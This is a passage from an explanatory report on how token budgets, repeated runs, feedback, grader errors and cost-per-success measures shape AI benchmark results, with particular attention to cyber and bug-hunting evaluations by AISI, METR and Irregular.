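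McFadyen and colleagues left the cyber tasks out of this comparison, but they classify them as tasks that keep their state, so the results might be closer to those on TerminalBench than to those on HealthBench. AISI's data partly supports this. About 8% of its tasks had no solution within the first 10 million tokens of any run, so splitting 50 million tokens into five runs of 10 million would have missed all of them. The five shorter runs might still have solved other tasks that a single long run missed. AISI could calculate the net effect from its existing data, which includes five runs of up to 50 million tokens on each task.

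That calculation wouldn't show how a team should search a large program, because the ten runs in the comparison were all on the same task, while Anthropic's thousand runs were mostly on different files. If repeating a task gains little, that is weak evidence against searching more of the code.

In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, joelbkr writes that a single attempt at RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended machine-learning tasks, typically levels off, while the best result from many shorter attempts keeps improving. Part of the difference may be because the models were older ones such as o1-preview. The tasks also show agents their scores as they work, so a scaffold can easily make many attempts and keep the best.

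### Why checking matters more as runs multiply

Many parallel runs are useful only if somebody can tell which ones succeeded. A captured flag or a crash confirms success at almost no cost. METR (2026) cites a 2024 study by Brown and colleagues in which the share of problems solved by at least one attempt kept growing as the number of attempts rose by four orders of magnitude. Without an automatic check, methods for picking the right answer, such as a majority vote, stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

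In a search for flaws without an automatic check, people have to review the reports. If c is the cost of a run, r the average number of reports per run, v the cost of reviewing one report and p the chance that a run finds a real flaw, then

cost per real flaw = (c + r × v) / p

Suppose each run costs $2, one run in ten produces a report, one report in 20 describes a real flaw, and each review costs $100. Finding one real flaw then takes an average of 200 runs and 20 reviews, which cost $400 and $2,000, for a total of $2,400. Halving the price of the model lowers the total only to $2,200. Spending another $2 per run to have the agent check its own findings lowers it to $1,850 if the checks remove half of the false reports. Longer runs can therefore save money even if they find no additional flaws.

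A checker that makes mistakes can also make extra runs look more useful than they are, because each failed attempt is another chance for it to mark a failure as a success. On Humanity's Last Exam, the grading model wrongly accepted one of 2,186 incorrect answers, so this effect can explain at most about half a point of the 18.9-point gain.

The 28.3-point gain on HealthBench is less certain, because some of it may come from grading errors. McFadyen and colleagues regraded a sample with two stronger models. Where those two agreed, the original grader had scored answers more than 0.2 too high 17% of the time and more than 0.2 too low 18% of the time, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. They argue that such errors cancel out, which is true of an average. But a task here counts as solved if any of ten attempts passes, so scores that are too high affect the result more than scores that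 are too low.

### How much a bug hunter knows

Outside cybersecurity, the kind of feedback that AISI's cyber agents received helped most on Humanity's Last Exam. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmitting answers added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On FrontierMath, it added 7.5 points with feedback and 5.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Feedback also seemed to reduce the number of submissions needed on TerminalBench, where agents got 90% of the benefit of resubmitting within five submissions with feedback and 14 without.

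In the runs without feedback, the agent didn't learn whether an answer was right, but the evaluators counted the run as a success if any of its submissions was correct. A bug hunter may lack that advantage, because someone with ten candidate findings has to choose which to report. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that reached a correct answer stayed with it. In a small pilot, a model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

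When someone is looking for memory errors, a crash provides almost the same feedback that AISI's agents had, but it doesn't show that the flaw matters. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out that the vulnerable code may not run in the configuration people use, or that an attacker may be unable to send it input. An agent that keeps failing on a capture-the-flag task can also infer that it should try another approach, whereas an agent that finds nothing in a file may be looking at code with no flaws. Flaws in a program's logic often cause no crash, so AISI's results may overstate how much extra tokens would help find them.

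### The cost-per-success curve

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that an attack can be cheap even if it rarely succeeds, so evaluators should report the cost per success as well as the success rate. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) had already used the same measure for language models in general. According to METR, that framework picks the cheapest option for each problem, and a human expert is one of the options.

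On one of Irregular's own challenges, which involved a misused cryptographic scheme, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. On another, which required moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. Irregular concludes that evaluators should treat such challenges as practically solved.

The second figure may be very uncertain. Irregular doesn't give the number of runs, but 4.16% is consistent with one success in 24. If that was the result, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could be from $190 to $38,000.

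Failed runs account for nearly all of the cost. The average successful run on that challenge cost $7.15, because it stopped at the goal, while failed runs could continue for up to 1,000 turns. If there was one success in 24 runs, stopping every run at $7.15 would have reduced the cost per success from $965 to $172. But Irregular could have known to use that limit only after the runs, and the next success might cost $30.

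The best cap therefore has to balance stopping runs too soon against prolonging hopeless ones. AISI expects the cost per success to be high at small budgets, because few runs succeed, and to fall as more of them finish. It expects the cost to rise again once most of the extra tokens go to agents that have made a fatal error, followed a fruitless path or met a problem they can't solve. AISI and Irregular both found this fall and rise on subsets of their difficult challenges.

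The next table uses invented numbers for one run on each of 100 tasks. A failed run costs the full cap, and a successful run costs the smallest cap in the table at which it succeeds. For example, a task solved under the $5 cap but not the $2 cap costs $5.

| Cap per run | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per success | Cost of each additional success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2 | $100 | $50 | $50 |
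| $2 | 8 | $198 | $25 | $16 |
| $5 | 30 | $474 | $16 | $13 |
| $10 | 38 | $824 | $22 | $44 |
| $20 | 44 | $1,444 | $33 | $103 |
| $50 | 50 | $3,124 | $62 | $280 |

The $5 cap gives the lowest cost per success, but the model solves 20 more tasks with the $50 cap. An evaluator who used the $5 cap would miss 40% of the tasks the model can solve in this test. The $5 cap suits a team that has plenty of similar targets and wants the most successes for its money. An evaluator assessing what a well-funded attacker could do needs the $50 cap or a higher one, since $280 for each additional success would hardly deter such an attacker.

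The average can also understate the cost of the hardest tasks. With the $50 cap, a success costs $62 on average, but the last six cost $280 each. The cost of each additional success is therefore a better guide to whether to raise the cap further.

Irregular says the measure suits attackers who can try many targets and lose little when they fail. It is less useful when a failed attempt alerts the defenders or closes the way in, because the chance of success in the first few attempts then matters more than the price. A team searching its own copy of a program doesn't have this problem.

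### Where more spending brought little

Older models gained less from larger budgets in AISI's March study. On FrontierMath, the two oldest of the six models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, also levelled off sooner than most of the later ones.

On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens. Resubmitting answers helped, but 90% of the benefit came within three submissions. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the questions may depend on knowledge the model either has or lacks, though the grader or the scaffold could also explain the plateau.

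The evidence from defensive work is mixed, but extra spending can help at least some models search security logs. DeepSeek v4 Flash showed no clear gain on this task when Kassianik and colleagues doubled its cap, and it gained nothing between $0.80 and $2.10 in their recorded runs. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 2.6 points (0.0 to 7.1) in those runs, and GPT-5.5 gained 6.9 (1.6 to 13.6), more than it had gained on Cybench.

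Kassianik and colleagues think extra money often pays for more searches after the agent has already missed the important field in the logs. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with 603 tool calls in total, while DeepSeek v4 Flash made 4,450 and scored 21 points lower. The questions are also public and old, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 earned about half of the points without any tools, so a larger budget could affect only part of their scores.

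AISI also notes in its March study that METR's results suggest weaker gains on some software engineering tasks. The later tests partly support this. According to AISI, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%, but budgets above the largest in common use added little. On SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of the unsolved runs ended because the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer, not because it ran out of tokens.

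That ending was partly the evaluators' choice, because their scaffold stopped a run when a second model judged three or more consecutive submissions equivalent. This saves money on agents that are stuck, but it also stops any that would have changed course later. In his post, METR's joelbkr argues that many benchmarks understate what models can do and says METR doesn't yet know where extra tokens stop helping. His example is a benchmark on training language models, where agents are allowed ten hours but some stop after two to four, although longer runs tend to score higher.

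### Choosing a budget at a bearable cost

The most informative option is to publish the score at every budget up to the cap. Evaluators can calculate these scores from the runs they already have. Few evaluators publish enough detail for readers to interpret even a single score. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources that report results on the benchmarks they studied, and found that 42 gave no token limit and 34 didn't say how many runs each task had.

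Such a curve can't show what agents would do differently under a smaller limit. METR thinks evaluators should ideally tell agents their budget, but that would mean paying for a new set of runs at each budget.

Evaluators can also raise the cap until the curve flattens. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether a model has stopped solving new tasks as its budget grows. However, a curve can flatten and then rise again. If a suite has many tasks that need less than 5 million tokens and a few that need more than 30 million, its curve will be flat between those two budgets, and an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would miss the later rise. Including some tasks that take human experts much longer than the rest would reduce the risk of stopping too early, since such tasks tend to need more tokens.

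Spending more only on unsolved tasks can save a lot when each task has several runs. In the invented suite, five runs per task with a $50 cap would cost $15,620. Suppose the evaluator instead caps all five runs at $5, then continues one run up to $50 on each of the 70 tasks still unsolved. If every run on a task behaves the same way, this solves the same 50 tasks for $5,020.

The saving leaves evaluators with less information about the hard tasks, where one long run can easily miss a solution that another would find. Selective retries can also inflate a score. If a model has a 20% chance on each of 100 tasks, it solves about 20 on the first attempt. A second attempt at the other 80 solves about 16 more. The total is then 36, although the model's chance of success on each attempt is still 20%, so evaluators should report the two rounds separately. METR similarly warns that giving every task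 the same budget measures something different from moving money towards harder tasks.

Extrapolating from cheaper runs would save the most, and AISI is developing ways to do it. In a made-up example, a model scores 20% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 10 million. If each fivefold increase adds ten points, the model would score 40% with 50 million. But if each measured score comes from separate runs and has a margin of error of 5 points, the margin on the prediction is about 11 points, even if the trend continues exactly. The true curve might also flatten, or steepen once the budget is large enough for the model to complete a group of long tasks.

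Results from an earlier model are also only a rough guide. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Before relying on a prediction, an evaluator could test it with a few full-length runs on randomly chosen tasks.

Irregular recommends that evaluators report how much they spent on each unsolved task before giving up. If many identical, independent runs all fail, the success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, where n is the number of runs. The expected cost per success is then at least a third of the total spent. After $10,000 of failed runs, a success would probably cost more than $3,300 on average with the same setup. After $2 of failed runs, the lower bound is only about 70 cents, which is too low to be informative.
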